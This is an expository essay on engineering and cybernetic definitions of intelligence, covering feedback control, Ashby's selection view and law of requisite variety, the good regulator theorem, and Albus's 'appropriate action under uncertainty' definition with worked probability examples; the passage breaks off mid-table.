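# Engineering Definitions of Intelligence: Appropriate Action under Uncertainty and Control of the Environment

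## Goals, feedback and uncertainty

Engineering definitions of intelligence are based on what a system achieves. They come from control engineering, the discipline behind thermostats, autopilots and industrial robots, and from cybernetics, which began in the 1940s as a joint study of control in machines and animals. A *system* is the machine, organism or group whose intelligence is in question. Its *environment* is everything outside the system that affects it or is affected by it.

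Albus (1991), in *Outline for a Theory of Intelligence*, held that a useful definition of intelligence should cover everything from a thermostat to the most sophisticated computer anyone could build, and from an insect to Einstein. Albus, who worked on robots at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, wanted it to include both a robot spot-welding a car body and a bee finding its way across a field of wild flowers.

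The thermostat, the bee and the chess champion have almost nothing in common internally. But each has a *goal*, meaning a state or outcome against which someone can judge its behaviour (a room at 65°F, nectar brought back to the hive, checkmate), and an environment that can prevent it from reaching that goal. A definition that covers all three therefore has to be based on results. Albus defines intelligence, in brief, as the ability to act so as to raise the probability of success in an uncertain environment.

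### What a working definition is for

Wang's *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* separates a dictionary definition, which describes how people already use a word and can be settled by surveys of usage, from a working definition, which prescribes a use for some purpose. An engineering definition of intelligence is a working definition. A researcher or a team proposes it, and its value depends on what people can do with it. With a useful one, an engineer can decide what to build, judge which of two designs is better, and write a specification that a finished machine can pass or fail.

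Wang judges working definitions by their similarity to ordinary usage, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity, four tests that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap devised for the concept of probability. The tests conflict with one another, and Wang concedes that each researcher weighs them subjectively. A scale of intelligence that starts at the thermostat is simple, and it can be exact once someone has fixed the goal, but it departs from ordinary usage because, as Wang remarks, most people do not call even a sorting program intelligent. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much the definition lets engineers do, which depends in turn on how goals, feedback and uncertainty work in a real machine.

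### The control loop

The household thermostat is the usual teaching example, and Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, the opening chapter of an engineering textbook, explains it part by part. Suppose it is 50°F outside and the thermostat has held the house at 55°F overnight. At 6 a.m. the setting changes to 65°F, which becomes the new *reference value*, the value at which a control system is meant to hold a quantity.

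A sensor measures the room at 55°F. The controller subtracts the measurement from the reference value of 65°F and gets an *error* of 10 degrees. Because the room is too cold, the controller opens the gas valve, and the furnace puts heat into the house faster than the house loses it. When the room warms slightly past 65°F, the furnace shuts off. The room then cools to slightly below 65°F and the furnace lights again. Each new sensor reading carries the result of the last action back to the controller, and this return of information is *feedback*. Heat leaking out through the walls and roof is a *disturbance*, a change from outside that pushes the controlled quantity away from its reference value. Wind and open doors increase this heat loss.

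The controller doesn't need to identify the disturbance. An open window and a sudden frost both make the room too cold, and the same response corrects either. But feedback can't make up for a furnace that is too small, so the furnace must be able to produce more heat than the house loses on the worst day of the year.

The same textbook quantifies the benefit using a simplified cruise control. One degree of throttle adds 10 mph to a car's speed, and a 1% uphill grade reduces it by 5 mph. The driver wants 65 mph. An *open-loop* controller doesn't use the speedometer. It divides 65 by 10 and sets the throttle at 6.5 degrees. A *closed-loop* controller subtracts the speedometer reading from 65 to get the error, then sets the throttle at ten times that error. The last row of the table applies the same equations to an engine that responds 10% less to the throttle.

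| Condition | Open loop | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|
| Level road | 65.00 mph | 64.36 mph |
| 1% uphill grade | 60.00 mph | 64.31 mph |
| Level road, engine 10% weaker | 58.50 mph | 64.29 mph |

On the level road, the open-loop controller does better, holding exactly the desired speed because its designer knew the engine exactly and nothing interfered. The closed-loop controller runs slightly slow because this simple design needs some error to keep the throttle open. Once the road tilts or the engine ages, the closed-loop controller does better. The hill slows its car by only 1/101 as much as it slows the open-loop car.

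A multiplier above ten would shrink the error further, but only up to a point. Real cars and rooms take time to respond, so a controller that reacts too strongly to outdated readings overshoots in one direction and then the other. A public-address system squeals when the volume is too high because of the same kind of loop.

### Purpose without a mind

Engineers had used such feedback loops since the steam-engine governors of the nineteenth century. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) applied them to philosophy. The three (a physiologist, a mathematician and an engineer) proposed to study any object, living or not, using only its inputs (the outside events that change it) and its outputs (the changes it makes in its surroundings).

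On this approach, behaviour is purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed to a goal, which the paper describes as a final condition where the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with something else. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism meets this definition. A clock is built for a purpose, but its behaviour is not purposeful because its movement does not tend toward a final condition. A roulette wheel also fails to meet the definition, since it is designed to behave without purpose.

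The weak point of this definition is the phrase "can interpret". Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that the definition was vague and "operationally largely meaningless", so they defined a narrower class. They reserved the word *teleological*, an old philosophical term for behaviour explained by its end, for behaviour controlled by negative feedback, in which the returning signal reduces the error instead of adding to it. An experimenter can test for this by moving the target while the torpedo is running and seeing whether the torpedo changes course. A snake striking at a frog fails the test because the strike is over before information about the frog's movement could travel from the eye through the nervous system to the muscles. The snake needs a signal from the frog to aim, but no signal from the frog guides the strike once it has begun.

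Rosenblueth and colleagues ranked the behaviour of systems that use feedback by how much prediction it involves. An amoeba merely follows the source that attracts it. A cat chasing a mouse runs toward where the mouse will be, which is first-order prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes second-order prediction, because the thrower must foresee the paths of both the target and the stone. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that humans may differ from other mammals partly in the order of prediction they can reach, but offered no measurements for this. Their ranking is an early sketch of a scale that includes amoebas, cats, people and machines, regardless of what they are made of.

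The paper motivates its definition with the mental experience of lifting a glass of water, in which a person chooses the purpose but not which muscles to use. But the definition itself contains no mental terms, and it applies to the torpedo and the cat in the same words.

The idea came out of war work. Wiener (1948) recalls in *Cybernetics* that aeroplanes had become so fast that gunners had to aim at the point where the plane would be when the shell arrived. He and Bigelow set out to build a device that would predict that point. Since the pilot and the gunner were both parts of the problem, they needed to describe human action in the same equations as the machinery, and they settled on feedback. They knew that a badly adjusted feedback loop swings back and forth ever more widely, so they asked Rosenblueth whether any illness did this to people. Patients with damage to the cerebellum, a region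 at the back of the brain, do have this problem. They may swing a hand past an object, then past it again on the way back, and spill a glass of water before it reaches the mouth. Wiener took this as significant confirmation. It is good evidence that feedback guides reaching and grasping, but much weaker evidence about purposes such as winning a chess game, where the error at any moment is far harder to define.

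The historian Pickering writes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the predictor was not a success. He traces the founding of the new field to the decision to extend the feedback account from servomechanisms (machines that steer by their own error) to organisms and to intentional action in general. Engineers, physiologists and mathematicians met at Princeton in the winter of 1943–44 and found that they could use one another's concepts. In 1947 Wiener's circle named the subject cybernetics, from the Greek for steersman, which is also the root of "governor". In an interview recounted in Gaian Systems' *Organism and Artifact*, the anthropologist Margaret Mead later called the 1943 article "the first great paper on cybernetics". In the 1950s computer science produced a rival picture, symbolic AI, which Pickering contrasts with the cybernetic image of a brain connected to the world through feedback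 loops.

### Why uncertainty matters

Feedback has drawbacks, and a designer who could do without it would leave it out. It needs a sensor and can set off oscillations. It also lets the sensor's noise affect the behaviour of the whole system, as FBSwiki's *Introduction*, the companion page to a control textbook, points out.

*Deterministic Planning*, a chapter in David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook of artificial intelligence, sets out the conditions under which a system can work out a sequence of actions in advance. Among other things, the system must be able to predict what its actions will do and observe the current state of the environment completely, and nothing outside its control can change the environment. For example, if a house loses heat at a constant 4 kilowatts and has a 20-kilowatt furnace, a timer that runs the furnace for 12 minutes in every hour replaces the loss exactly.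 A room that starts at 65°F will stay close to that temperature indefinitely, without a thermometer. If wind raises the loss to 6 kilowatts, the furnace needs to run for 18 minutes in every hour, but the timer still runs it for 12, so the room gets colder. A thermostat would respond to the falling temperature by running the furnace for longer, even if nobody knew about the wind.

Each of the conditions can fail separately. Part of the state may be unknown, as when a thermostat in a living room with a fire reads 68°F while the study is cold. The sensor may be noisy, so that its reading changes even when the room's temperature is constant. Or an action may not have its expected effect. Wiener's example is a railway signalman who pulls a lever but cannot assume that the signal has moved, because snow may have bent the arm. Every signal therefore has a telltale in the tower that shows its actual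 position.

Under these conditions, success is a matter of probability. Someone must first choose a *criterion of success*, a rule for deciding whether, or how far, a system has reached its goal. Suppose an evening counts as a success if the room stays within two degrees of 65°F throughout. If the timer achieves this on 60 of 100 winter evenings and the thermostat on 95, their estimated probabilities of success are 0.60 and 0.95, so the two devices can be compared on a common scale.

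Poole and Mackworth warn in *Foundations of Computational Agents*, an earlier edition of the same textbook, that a system whose only goal was to minimise the probability of injury in a car accident would never get into a car, or even walk along a pavement. Some failures are also much worse than others, which a probability of success alone does not show.

### Measuring uncertainty in bits

How uncertain is an environment, and how much does a sensor reading help? The standard measure comes from the theory of telephone and telegraph signals. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, defined the *entropy* of a set of possible outcomes as

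H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each outcome and the sum runs over all of them. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the *bit*. A fair coin has two outcomes of probability ½ and an entropy of 1 bit. A fair four-sided die has four outcomes of probability ¼ and an entropy of 2 bits, which matches the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to find out how the die fell. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, because a guess of "heads" will usually be right. A coin with two heads has none. For a given number of outcomes, entropy is highest when all are equally likely.

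*Mutual information* measures, in bits, how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another on average. It equals the entropy of the second quantity minus the average entropy that remains once the first is known. Suppose someone rolls the four-sided die out of sight and truthfully reports whether the result is high (3 or 4) or low (1 or 2). Two possibilities remain, so the uncertainty drops from 2 bits to 1, and the report carries 1 bit about the die. If the report is wrong one time in ten, like a noisy sensor, a listener who hears "high" should give 3 and 4 a probability of 0.45 each, and 1 and 2 a probability of 0.05 each. The entropy of those probabilities is 1.47 bits, so the report carries only 0.53 bits. An unrelated coin toss would carry 0 bits about the die. Shannon proved that mutual information is never negative, which means that, on average, knowing one thing does not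 make another more uncertain.

The calculation works for actions as well as for sensors. If the position of the gas valve strongly predicts the temperature of the room half an hour later, the mutual information between the two is high. If somebody has disconnected the furnace, it is zero. But mutual information does not measure whether the result was useful. In *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver's Introduction*, written to introduce Shannon's theory, Weaver cautions that information in this sense is unrelated to meaning, and that an important message and pure nonsense can carry the same amount. If a thermostat is wired backwards, so that it heats a warm room and leaves a cold one unheated, the valve position may still carry plenty of information about the later temperature.

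## Intelligence as appropriate selection in cybernetics

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow explained purpose in terms of feedback but gave no way to calculate how much a purposeful system can achieve. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby devised one and based a definition of intelligence on it. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), he suggested that "intellectual power" may be equivalent to "power of appropriate selection". He pursued the idea in "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier" (1956) and in *What is an intelligent machine?* (1961), a paper for a Los Angeles computer conference. On this view, a system is intelligent to the extent that it selects the right option from many possibilities more often than chance would.

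The argument has four premises:

1. To solve a problem is to pick out an acceptable element from a set of possibilities.
2. A system that persistently picks out acceptable elements shows in its behaviour what people call intelligence.
3. Selection is a quantity, which one can express in bits.
4. A system can select better than chance only as a result of information that it has received and processed.

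It follows that no system's intelligence can exceed its capacity to receive and process information. Ashby applied this limit to both people and computers, but he also held that engineers could make machines as intelligent as they pleased within it.

Ashby supported the first premise with examples from puzzle books. Finding the number of apples in John's sack means selecting one number from all numbers, and solving a word puzzle means selecting one arrangement of letters from all arrangements. He found it difficult to think of any problem, playful or serious, that did not come down to selection. He supported the second premise with examples from intelligence tests. A child who names a common object selects one word from all words, and a child who explains how to find a ball lost in a field selects one of the few suitable paths. The second premise is only about behaviour. In 1961 Ashby set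 aside any processes peculiar to the living brain, treating them as neither intelligent nor stupid.

A pack of cards illustrates the third premise. Picking out one card from 52 takes log₂ 52, or about 5.7 bits of selection. Learning the suit provides 2 of those bits and leaves 13 possible cards. After another 3 bits the card is still uncertain, and identifying it takes at least 0.7 bits more.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. A candidate who cannot see the questions in a four-option examination will get about a quarter of them right. A lucky candidate may do better once, but nobody can do better reliably without information. That information doesn't have to arrive during the examination, since the candidate may have memorised the answers the night before. Similarly, a machine may choose well because of information its designer built into it. Ashby accepted this, and treated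 the making of a machine as an act of selection, by a designer or by natural selection. "Information received" therefore has to include the information that went into the system when someone built it or when it evolved.

### The law of requisite variety

Ashby gave the fourth premise a mathematical basis by studying *regulators*, the parts of a system that counter disturbances. He began with a game in which one player picks a row of a table, which stands for a disturbance. A second player sees the row and picks a column, which stands for a response. The letter where the two cross is the outcome, and the second player wants as few different outcomes as possible. Here is a table with four disturbances and two responses.

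| Disturbance | Response α | Response β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b |
| 2 | b | a |
| 3 | c | d |
| 4 | d | c |

If the second player always answers α, all four outcomes occur. By answering α to disturbances 1 and 3 and β to 2 and 4, the player gets only a and c. No strategy can produce fewer outcomes. Each letter appears only once in each of the two columns, so it can result from at most two disturbances, and four disturbances must produce at least 4/2 = 2 different outcomes.

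Suppose the four disturbances are equally likely, so their entropy is 2 bits. A choice between two responses has an entropy of at most 1 bit. Any one outcome can follow at most two of the four disturbances, so no outcome can occur more than half the time, and the entropy of the outcomes cannot fall below 1 bit.

The same counting works for a table of any size. With r rows and c columns there are at least r/c outcomes. Ashby used the word *variety* for the number of distinguishable possibilities, usually expressed as a logarithm, which turns the division into a subtraction:

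V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

This is the law of requisite variety, which Ashby summed up as "only variety can destroy variety". Because it is a theorem about tables, no new device or electronic circuit can overturn it. But it sets only a lower limit on the variety of outcomes. For example, if the β column above contained e, f, g and h, the second player would face four different outcomes under every strategy.

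The derivation also needs a condition: no outcome may appear twice in the same column. In physical terms, as long as the regulator sticks to one response, different disturbances must have different results. Many environments do not meet this condition. Ashby himself printed a table with five disturbances and four responses in which the second player can get outcome a every time, because every row contains an a. He extended the law to cover such cases. If an outcome can appear up to k times in a column, then

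V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − log₂ k − V(responses)

If rows 3 and 4 of the table above repeated rows 1 and 2, k would be 2, the limit would fall to 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 bits, and the same two responses would produce outcome a every time. For the same reason, a thermostat doesn't need separate responses to a frost and an open window, which both cool the room.

Short statements of the law can omit its condition. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), which applies cybernetics to AI agents, describes the law as meaning that a regulator with fewer states than its environment cannot neutralise all disturbances. Ashby's table of five disturbances and four responses is a counterexample.

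### From variety to information

Having many responses doesn't help a regulator that uses them at random. Ashby's second version of the law, which uses entropy, takes account of this. Let D be the disturbance, R the response and E the outcome. The condition on the table becomes the requirement that, for a given response, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance. Rewritten in terms of I(D;R), the mutual information between the disturbance and the response, Ashby's result is

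H(E) ≥ H(D) − I(D;R)

The proof starts from the fact that knowing the response cannot, on average, make the outcome more uncertain. H(E) is therefore at least H(E|R), the entropy of E once R is known. By the condition, H(E|R) is at least H(D|R), which equals H(D) − I(D;R).

In the game with four disturbances, a player who picks columns by tossing a coin has two responses but no information about the row, so the outcomes keep all 2 bits of entropy. A player who can always tell whether the row is odd or even can reduce this to 1 bit. If the player gets this wrong one time in ten, the responses carry only 0.53 bits of information about the row, like the unreliable report about the die, and the outcomes keep 1.47 bits of entropy.

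Ashby concluded that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication. In one of his exercises, a ship's bridge can order one of nine engine speeds every five seconds and one of fifty rudder positions every second. Together these orders carry at most about 6.3 bits per second. Since such control is normally sufficient, the disturbances that threaten the ship, such as gusts, traffic and shoals, normally amount to no more than this rate. The estimate depends on the assumption that each disturbance needs its own response.

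### Amplifying intelligence

Ashby argued that people could build a machine that selects better than they do, even if information limits selection. He compared this to lifting a heavy load with a crane, whose driver supplies almost none of the power but controls a much larger supply from coal or oil. TIME's *Science* column made the same comparison with a bulldozer in its report on the intelligence amplifier.

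Selection can also work in two stages like this. Ashby imagined someone who has to correct the temperature of a water bath 100 times a day for a year. Each correction is a choice between raising and lowering the temperature, so the year's work takes 36,500 bits of selection. If designing a thermostat takes 1,000 bits, building one multiplies the designer's selection by about 36. The law still holds, because the thermostat gets the remaining information from the bath each time it measures the temperature. Ashby thought mammals develop in the same way. Their genes build a brain that can learn, the brain takes in information from its surroundings, and the adult can deal with far more than the genes could have specified.

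The figures for the water bath are invented, but the reasoning is sound, and it removes any general objection to machines that are more intelligent than their makers. It also makes the fourth premise harder to apply, because someone has to decide whose information to count. In some environments, a little information is enough for a large amount of selection. *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* describes cases in which a single observed bit has an arbitrarily large effect.

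For example, suppose a machine has a two-position switch, and a hidden coin toss each morning decides which position is correct. The machine makes a perfect part in the correct position and one of about a million (2²⁰) equally likely misshapen parts in the other. The day's part has an entropy of 11 bits if the operator guesses and zero if the operator knows how the coin fell, so one bit of information removes 11 bits of uncertainty.

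This does not contradict the extended law, because a huge number of different disturbances lead to the same perfect part, which makes k very large. But the simple claim that a system's selection cannot exceed the information it receives is false for a system considered on its own in an environment like this. As the essay on the single bit notes, such gains are possible only where the world is already set up to allow them, and here the machine's builder set it up. For the claim to hold, either the builder's contribution must count as part of the information, or the claim must be limited to environments in which different disturbances have different results.

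### Where the options come from

In Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence*, a dictionary entry that opens with Ashby's definition, the communication theorist Klaus Krippendorff bases an objection on the point that a system needs options before it can select. He describes intelligence as both drawing appropriate distinctions, which creates the options, and choosing well among them. Ashby dealt mostly with the choosing, as do intelligence tests, in which the tester has already fixed the alternatives. Krippendorff sees the first, creative part in innovations, avant-garde art and social deviance.

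Ashby's answer was that options are easy to generate. In his paper on the intelligence amplifier, as quoted in TIME, he wrote that "any random sequence, if long enough, will contain all the answers". A device that prints random letters will eventually print every proof and every design that letters can express, but recognising the right one takes intelligence. In his book, Ashby described a selector coupled to a second machine. The selector rejects the second machine's states one after another until an acceptable one appears.

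Searching a large set of possibilities one by one can take too long. Ashby considered the task of finding one particular atom in the visible universe, which he estimated to contain about 10⁷³ atoms. Testing a million atoms per second would take more than 10⁵⁷ centuries. But if someone could determine once a second which half of the remaining atoms contained the right one, the search would take just over four minutes.

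For most inventions, nobody can say which half of the possible designs contains the best one. Ashby knew that selecting by groups requires a problem with a suitable structure, and he thought the most important kind was a problem that divides into independent parts. A machine with 50 dials of 25 settings each has about 10⁷⁰ combinations, but if an engineer can test each dial separately, 1,250 trials are enough.

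Ashby's answer therefore works for inventions that someone can write in an existing notation and test, preferably in parts. It works less well for choosing the notation and the test. The set of all possible chess games contains every brilliant game, but not the rules of a new one. Ashby could reply that choosing which set to search is a selection from some larger set, but that leads to a regress. He ended a similar regress, about who builds the regulators that build other regulators, with natural selection. This explains how the ability to draw distinctions could have arisen, but it gives no way to measure that ability, whereas Ashby could measure choosing in bits.

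### Does a good regulator need a model?

The law of requisite variety limits what a regulator can achieve without specifying what it must contain. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) tried to show that a regulator must contain a model of whatever it regulates. If they were right, anything intelligent in Ashby's sense would need an internal model of its environment.

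They proved something narrower. Let S be the state of the thing to be regulated, R the regulator's response, and Z the outcome, which S and R together determine. They called a regulator optimal if it minimizes the entropy of Z. The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to the same state, that is, R is a function of S.

To see why, suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes gives a response that leads to one outcome and sometimes a response that leads to another. Overall, one of these outcomes is at least as common as the other. If the regulator always chose the response that leads to that outcome, the probabilities would become more unequal and the entropy would fall, so the original regulator was not optimal. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* gives an example with three equally likely states. In one of them the regulator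 tosses a coin, so one outcome has a probability of 5/6 and another 1/6, and the entropy is 0.65 bits. If the regulator always chose the response that leads to the more common outcome, the entropy would be zero. An optimal regulator can still alternate between two responses that lead to the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby excluded this as needless complexity.

They called the function from states to responses a "model" and concluded that the brain "must" model its environment. The proof does not support this. A function can give the same response to every state, so, as *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* points out, a regulator that always does the same thing can meet the theorem's requirements, though it is hardly a model of anything. John Wentworth's essay *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* adds that the proof gives the regulator perfect knowledge of S, so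 it doesn't have to work anything out. Low entropy is also a poor criterion of success, since a thermostat that reliably holds a room at 350°F achieves very low entropy.

Some writers have used the theorem to argue that machines are conscious. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) rejects that argument, arguing that the theorem concerns what regulation requires and has no bearing on experience. The paper still accepts the popular reading that a regulator must contain a model, which is more than Conant and Ashby proved.

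Control engineers have a stricter result, the internal model principle of Francis and Wonham (1976). *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) explains that, under certain assumptions, a controller that perfectly cancels a given class of disturbances must contain a copy of the process that generates them. To cancel a steady hum, for instance, the controller must contain something that oscillates at the same frequency. The classical proof covers only linear systems whose properties do not change over time.

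*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) keeps the claim about every good regulator but changes the meaning of "model". It calls a system a good regulator if there is a set of acceptable combined states of the system and its environment that the two never leave once they are in it. For each internal state of the system, an observer can list the environment states that occur with it in that set, and treat the list as the system's "belief" about its environment. The paper proves that these beliefs change over time as those of a consistent (if forgetful) reasoner would. Every good regulator can therefore be interpreted as having a model, but the model may be trivial. A doorstop, for example, has only one internal state, so its "belief" never changes.

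This version is correct and very general, but it doesn't help an engineer decide whether to build a model into a machine. The engineer has to know when a regulator needs a model. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) notes that classical results in control theory show only that an optimal controller can use a model, not that it has to.

Wentworth found conditions under which a good regulator must contain a model of the system it regulates. Suppose a scout surveys a valley in the morning and receives one of many possible orders in the afternoon. The scout must carry out the order as well as possible from memory, while remembering as little as possible. If the possible orders are varied enough, the scout must remember everything about the valley that could matter to any of them. Wentworth proved that the smallest sufficient memory is equivalent to the probabilities of the valley's possible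 states given what the scout saw, which is a model in the ordinary sense of the word.

More recent theorems about AI agents also rely on variety in the tasks, so they don't apply to a thermostat that only has to hold one room at 65°F. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) traces these theorems back to Conant and Ashby. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent which does nearly as well as possible under many different changes to its environment must have learned an approximate model of cause and effect in that environment. Richens and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result for agents that can reach many different multi-step goals in a single environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends this to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random, although the model one can extract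 from a randomised agent is less accurate.

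## Acting appropriately in an uncertain environment

Ashby could measure how much a system selects, but not whether the result is good. Albus made success part of his definition. In 1991 he defined intelligence as "the ability of a system to act appropriately in an uncertain environment", where an appropriate action is one that "increases the probability of success". A system succeeds, in his sense, when it reaches subgoals that serve its ultimate goal.

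Albus trained in physics and electrical engineering and designed electro-optical systems for more than 15 NASA spacecraft before he turned to robots. By 1991 he headed the robotics division at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where he had designed the control system for an experimental automated factory. He had also published a theory of how the cerebellum works, and he wanted a single theory for brains and machines.

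Albus insisted that a useful definition of intelligence must not be limited to behaviour that people don't understand. His definition therefore had to cover spot-welding robots, which engineers understand completely, as well as bees and Einstein, even though nobody can say how Einstein's brain arrived at relativity. Otherwise a machine would stop being intelligent as soon as someone explained how it worked, and a science of intelligence would have less to study each time it explained something.

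Engineers still cite the definition. *What Is an Intelligent System?* (Molina, 2026), a guide for systems engineers, gives it as an example of the view that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals.

### Ability, system and environment

NIST's *Measuring Performance of Systems with Autonomy*, a white paper for a 2000 workshop, adopts the 1991 definition and describes intelligence as a "potential ability" to solve a task in good time. Success also depends on other influences, some of them random, so a system can have the ability and still fail. A single success or failure is therefore weak evidence of how intelligent the system is.

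The system can be a group. Albus wanted to include a flock of geese that flies south for the winter and a pride of lions that pulls down a wildebeest. At a minimum, he required a system to sense its environment, make decisions and control its actions. A boulder that reliably rolls to the bottom of a hill therefore has no intelligence.

A system also includes its body. As NIST points out, a well-designed body can reduce what the controller has to do. A robot on four wide wheels may cross a room as reliably as a two-legged robot with a far more sophisticated controller. If crossing the room is all that counts, the definition gives no reason to call the two-legged robot more intelligent. Comparing the controllers themselves requires putting them in the same body.

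The workshop's advisory board argued by letter about whether the environment has to be uncertain. The workshop's moderator, Meystel, later collected the letters in *The Preliminary Discussions*. The AI researcher John Laird thought the condition unnecessary, because chess has no uncertainty and still requires intelligence. Chess does have fixed rules, and both players see the whole board. But a player doesn't know what the opponent will do, and nobody can calculate every line of play to the end, so in practice players choose between moves with better and worse chances of winning.

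Laird is right about problems that a system can solve completely, such as a simple endgame. The correct move is certain to win and a blunder is not, so one can tell which move is appropriate even though nothing is uncertain. The uncertainty condition is still useful because it excludes routines that work only when nothing goes wrong, like the furnace timer that runs regardless of the weather.

Dimitar Filev, an engineer at Ford, worried instead about *robust* controllers, which control engineers routinely design to tolerate small errors in the description of a machine. All of these controllers act appropriately in an uncertain environment, so Filev concluded that the type of uncertainty matters. He would credit a high level of intelligence to a vehicle that copes with a complete change in its operating conditions, but not to a cruise control that copes with a slightly weak engine, which is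 a much easier task.

### More probable than what?

The word "increases" implies a comparison, and Albus did not say with what. Written out, an action *a* is appropriate if

P(success | a, I) > P(success | b, I)

where *b* is a baseline action and *I* is the information on which someone assesses the two probabilities. The definition leaves both of them open.

Suppose a robot has one attempt to leave a room with two doors. One door is locked, and a fair coin toss decided which. The robot has a sensor that indicates the unlocked door and is right 80% of the time. If the robot goes where the sensor points, it gets out with probability 0.8. If it ignores the sensor and tosses a coin, the probability is 0.5, and if it goes to the other door, the probability is 0.2. If it stays where it is, it never gets out.

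The table shows how much each rule gains or loses against three possible baselines. The last column compares each rule with the best of the other rules.

| Rule | Probability of success | Against doing nothing | Against a random door | Against the best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the sensor | 0.8 | +0.8 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Defy the sensor | 0.2 | +0.2 | −0.3 | −0.6 |

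If the baseline is doing nothing, all three rules are appropriate, even acting against the sensor reading. This is too lenient, but the same baseline is too strict when doing nothing is the right thing to do. When a room is already at 65°F and losing no heat, a thermostat should leave the furnace off, but that is the same as doing nothing, so it cannot be more likely to succeed. Sometimes the baseline is also unclear. In one of Albus's examples, a duck lands in a high wind, and doing nothing could mean either folding its wings or holding them out.

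A random baseline gives the answers most people would expect here. Following the sensor is appropriate, and the other two rules are not. It also agrees with Ashby's idea that intelligence is selection better than chance. But its answers depend on how someone lists the options. Suppose the list also includes driving into any of eight sections of blank wall. A random choice among the ten options gets the robot out with probability 0.1, so defying the sensor, at 0.2, now beats chance, although neither the robot nor the room has changed.

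The strictest baseline is the best alternative. If the robot could take three independent readings and go with the majority, it would get out with probability 0.896, and following a single reading would no longer be appropriate. By this standard, a grandmaster who plays the second-best move acts inappropriately, and so does nearly every animal nearly all the time. That doesn't fit a definition designed to count insects as having some intelligence.

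For the range of systems Albus had in mind, the random baseline is the most defensible, provided that the task itself fixes the list of options. The best alternative is more useful as an upper limit than as a baseline. Following one reading is 0.3 better than chance and about 0.1 worse than the best the robot could do. An engineer comparing two designs can avoid the problem by using the existing machine as the baseline. But a claim that an action is appropriate is incomplete without a stated baseline.

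Albus later uses the word "base-line" for the success that a system expected before it began a task. Comparing this with the success it then observed shows whether the task finished on schedule and within its estimated cost. Expected success cannot be the missing baseline, because any system would do well against it by expecting little. Albus noticed the same effect in his formula for happiness, where low expectations raise the result, although he added that giving up hope may hurt as much as disappointment, at least in the short term.

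A robot that does the opposite of what the sensor indicates is like the thermostat wired backwards. It uses all 0.28 bits of information that the reading carries about the doors, just as a robot that follows the sensor does. Only the definition's reference to success distinguishes the two robots.

### Good decisions and good luck

The sensor is wrong in one run out of five. In those runs, a robot that follows it drives up to the locked door, while a robot that chooses by coin toss may get out. If both robots try identical rooms with identical sensor readings, only the sensor-following robot gets out in 40% of runs, and only the coin-tossing robot gets out in 10%. An observer who judges them by a single run in which only one gets out will therefore pick the worse decision-maker one time in five. Over 25 runs, the chance that the coin-tossing robot gets out at least as often as the other is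 below 2%.

Backgammon players face the same problem, since a bad move can win with lucky rolls. In one of the letters that Meystel collected, Larry Reeker of NIST passed on a solution described by Gerald Tesauro, who had written a very strong backgammon program. To grade a move, an analyst sets up the position that follows from each candidate move and has a computer play it to the end several thousand times, with different dice rolls each time. The move with the best average result counts as the right one, whatever happened in the actual game. The computer may itself play badly, but Tesauro reported that this mattered little in most positions, though programs of intermediate strength were less reliable about when to double the stakes.

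These averages treat the next roll of the dice as unknown, as it was for the player. The probabilities in the definition also depend on what is treated as unknown. The figure of 0.8 is the probability of success given only the sensor's reading. Given all the facts about the room, including whether the left door is locked, going left has a probability of success of 0 or 1. If the definition used those probabilities, an appropriate action would be whichever one happened to work, and nobody could tell skill from luck.

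Laird preferred to judge an action by the system's own estimate of whether it will work. A thermostat makes no such estimate, and an insect may not either, so this rule would exclude systems that Albus meant to include. It would also count actions as appropriate when the system's estimate is badly wrong. For example, a robot programmed to rely on a sensor that has failed and gives random readings may still assign a probability of 0.8 to getting out, but it will get out only half the time.

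A better rule is to use the probability that a well-informed observer would calculate from what the system has sensed and stored. The observer knows how often the sensor is right but not which door is locked. Molina similarly says that a system acts rationally if its decisions aim at the greatest success given its limited resources and the information available, which is usually partial and uncertain.

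This rule should treat looking as an action too, because otherwise it seems to reward ignorance. If the robot never switches its sensor on, each door has a probability of 0.5 given the information it has, so neither choice is a mistake. But switching on the sensor raises the probability of getting out from 0.5 to 0.8, so a robot that could have done so and didn't has made a poor decision before it moves.

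### Subgoals and the ultimate goal

Albus's definition of intelligence measures success by subgoals, provided they support the ultimate goal, because ultimate goals are usually too distant to guide action directly. In biology, he took the ultimate goal to be the propagation of genes. A bee looking for flowers gets no feedback about that, but it can find out within minutes whether it has reached nectar. Similarly, a designer of factory robots can't wait ten years to see whether a car body holds together before the robot makes its next weld. In both cases, on his account, something outside the system has set the ultimate goal.

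An action can make a useful subgoal more likely but the ultimate goal less likely. Suppose the robot in the room must deliver medicine to a hospital ward, and its sensor points to the left door. The left door leads to a long corridor, from which the robot reaches the ward in time on only one run in five. The right door opens directly onto the ward.

| Action | Gets out of the room | Delivers the medicine in time |
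|---|---|---|
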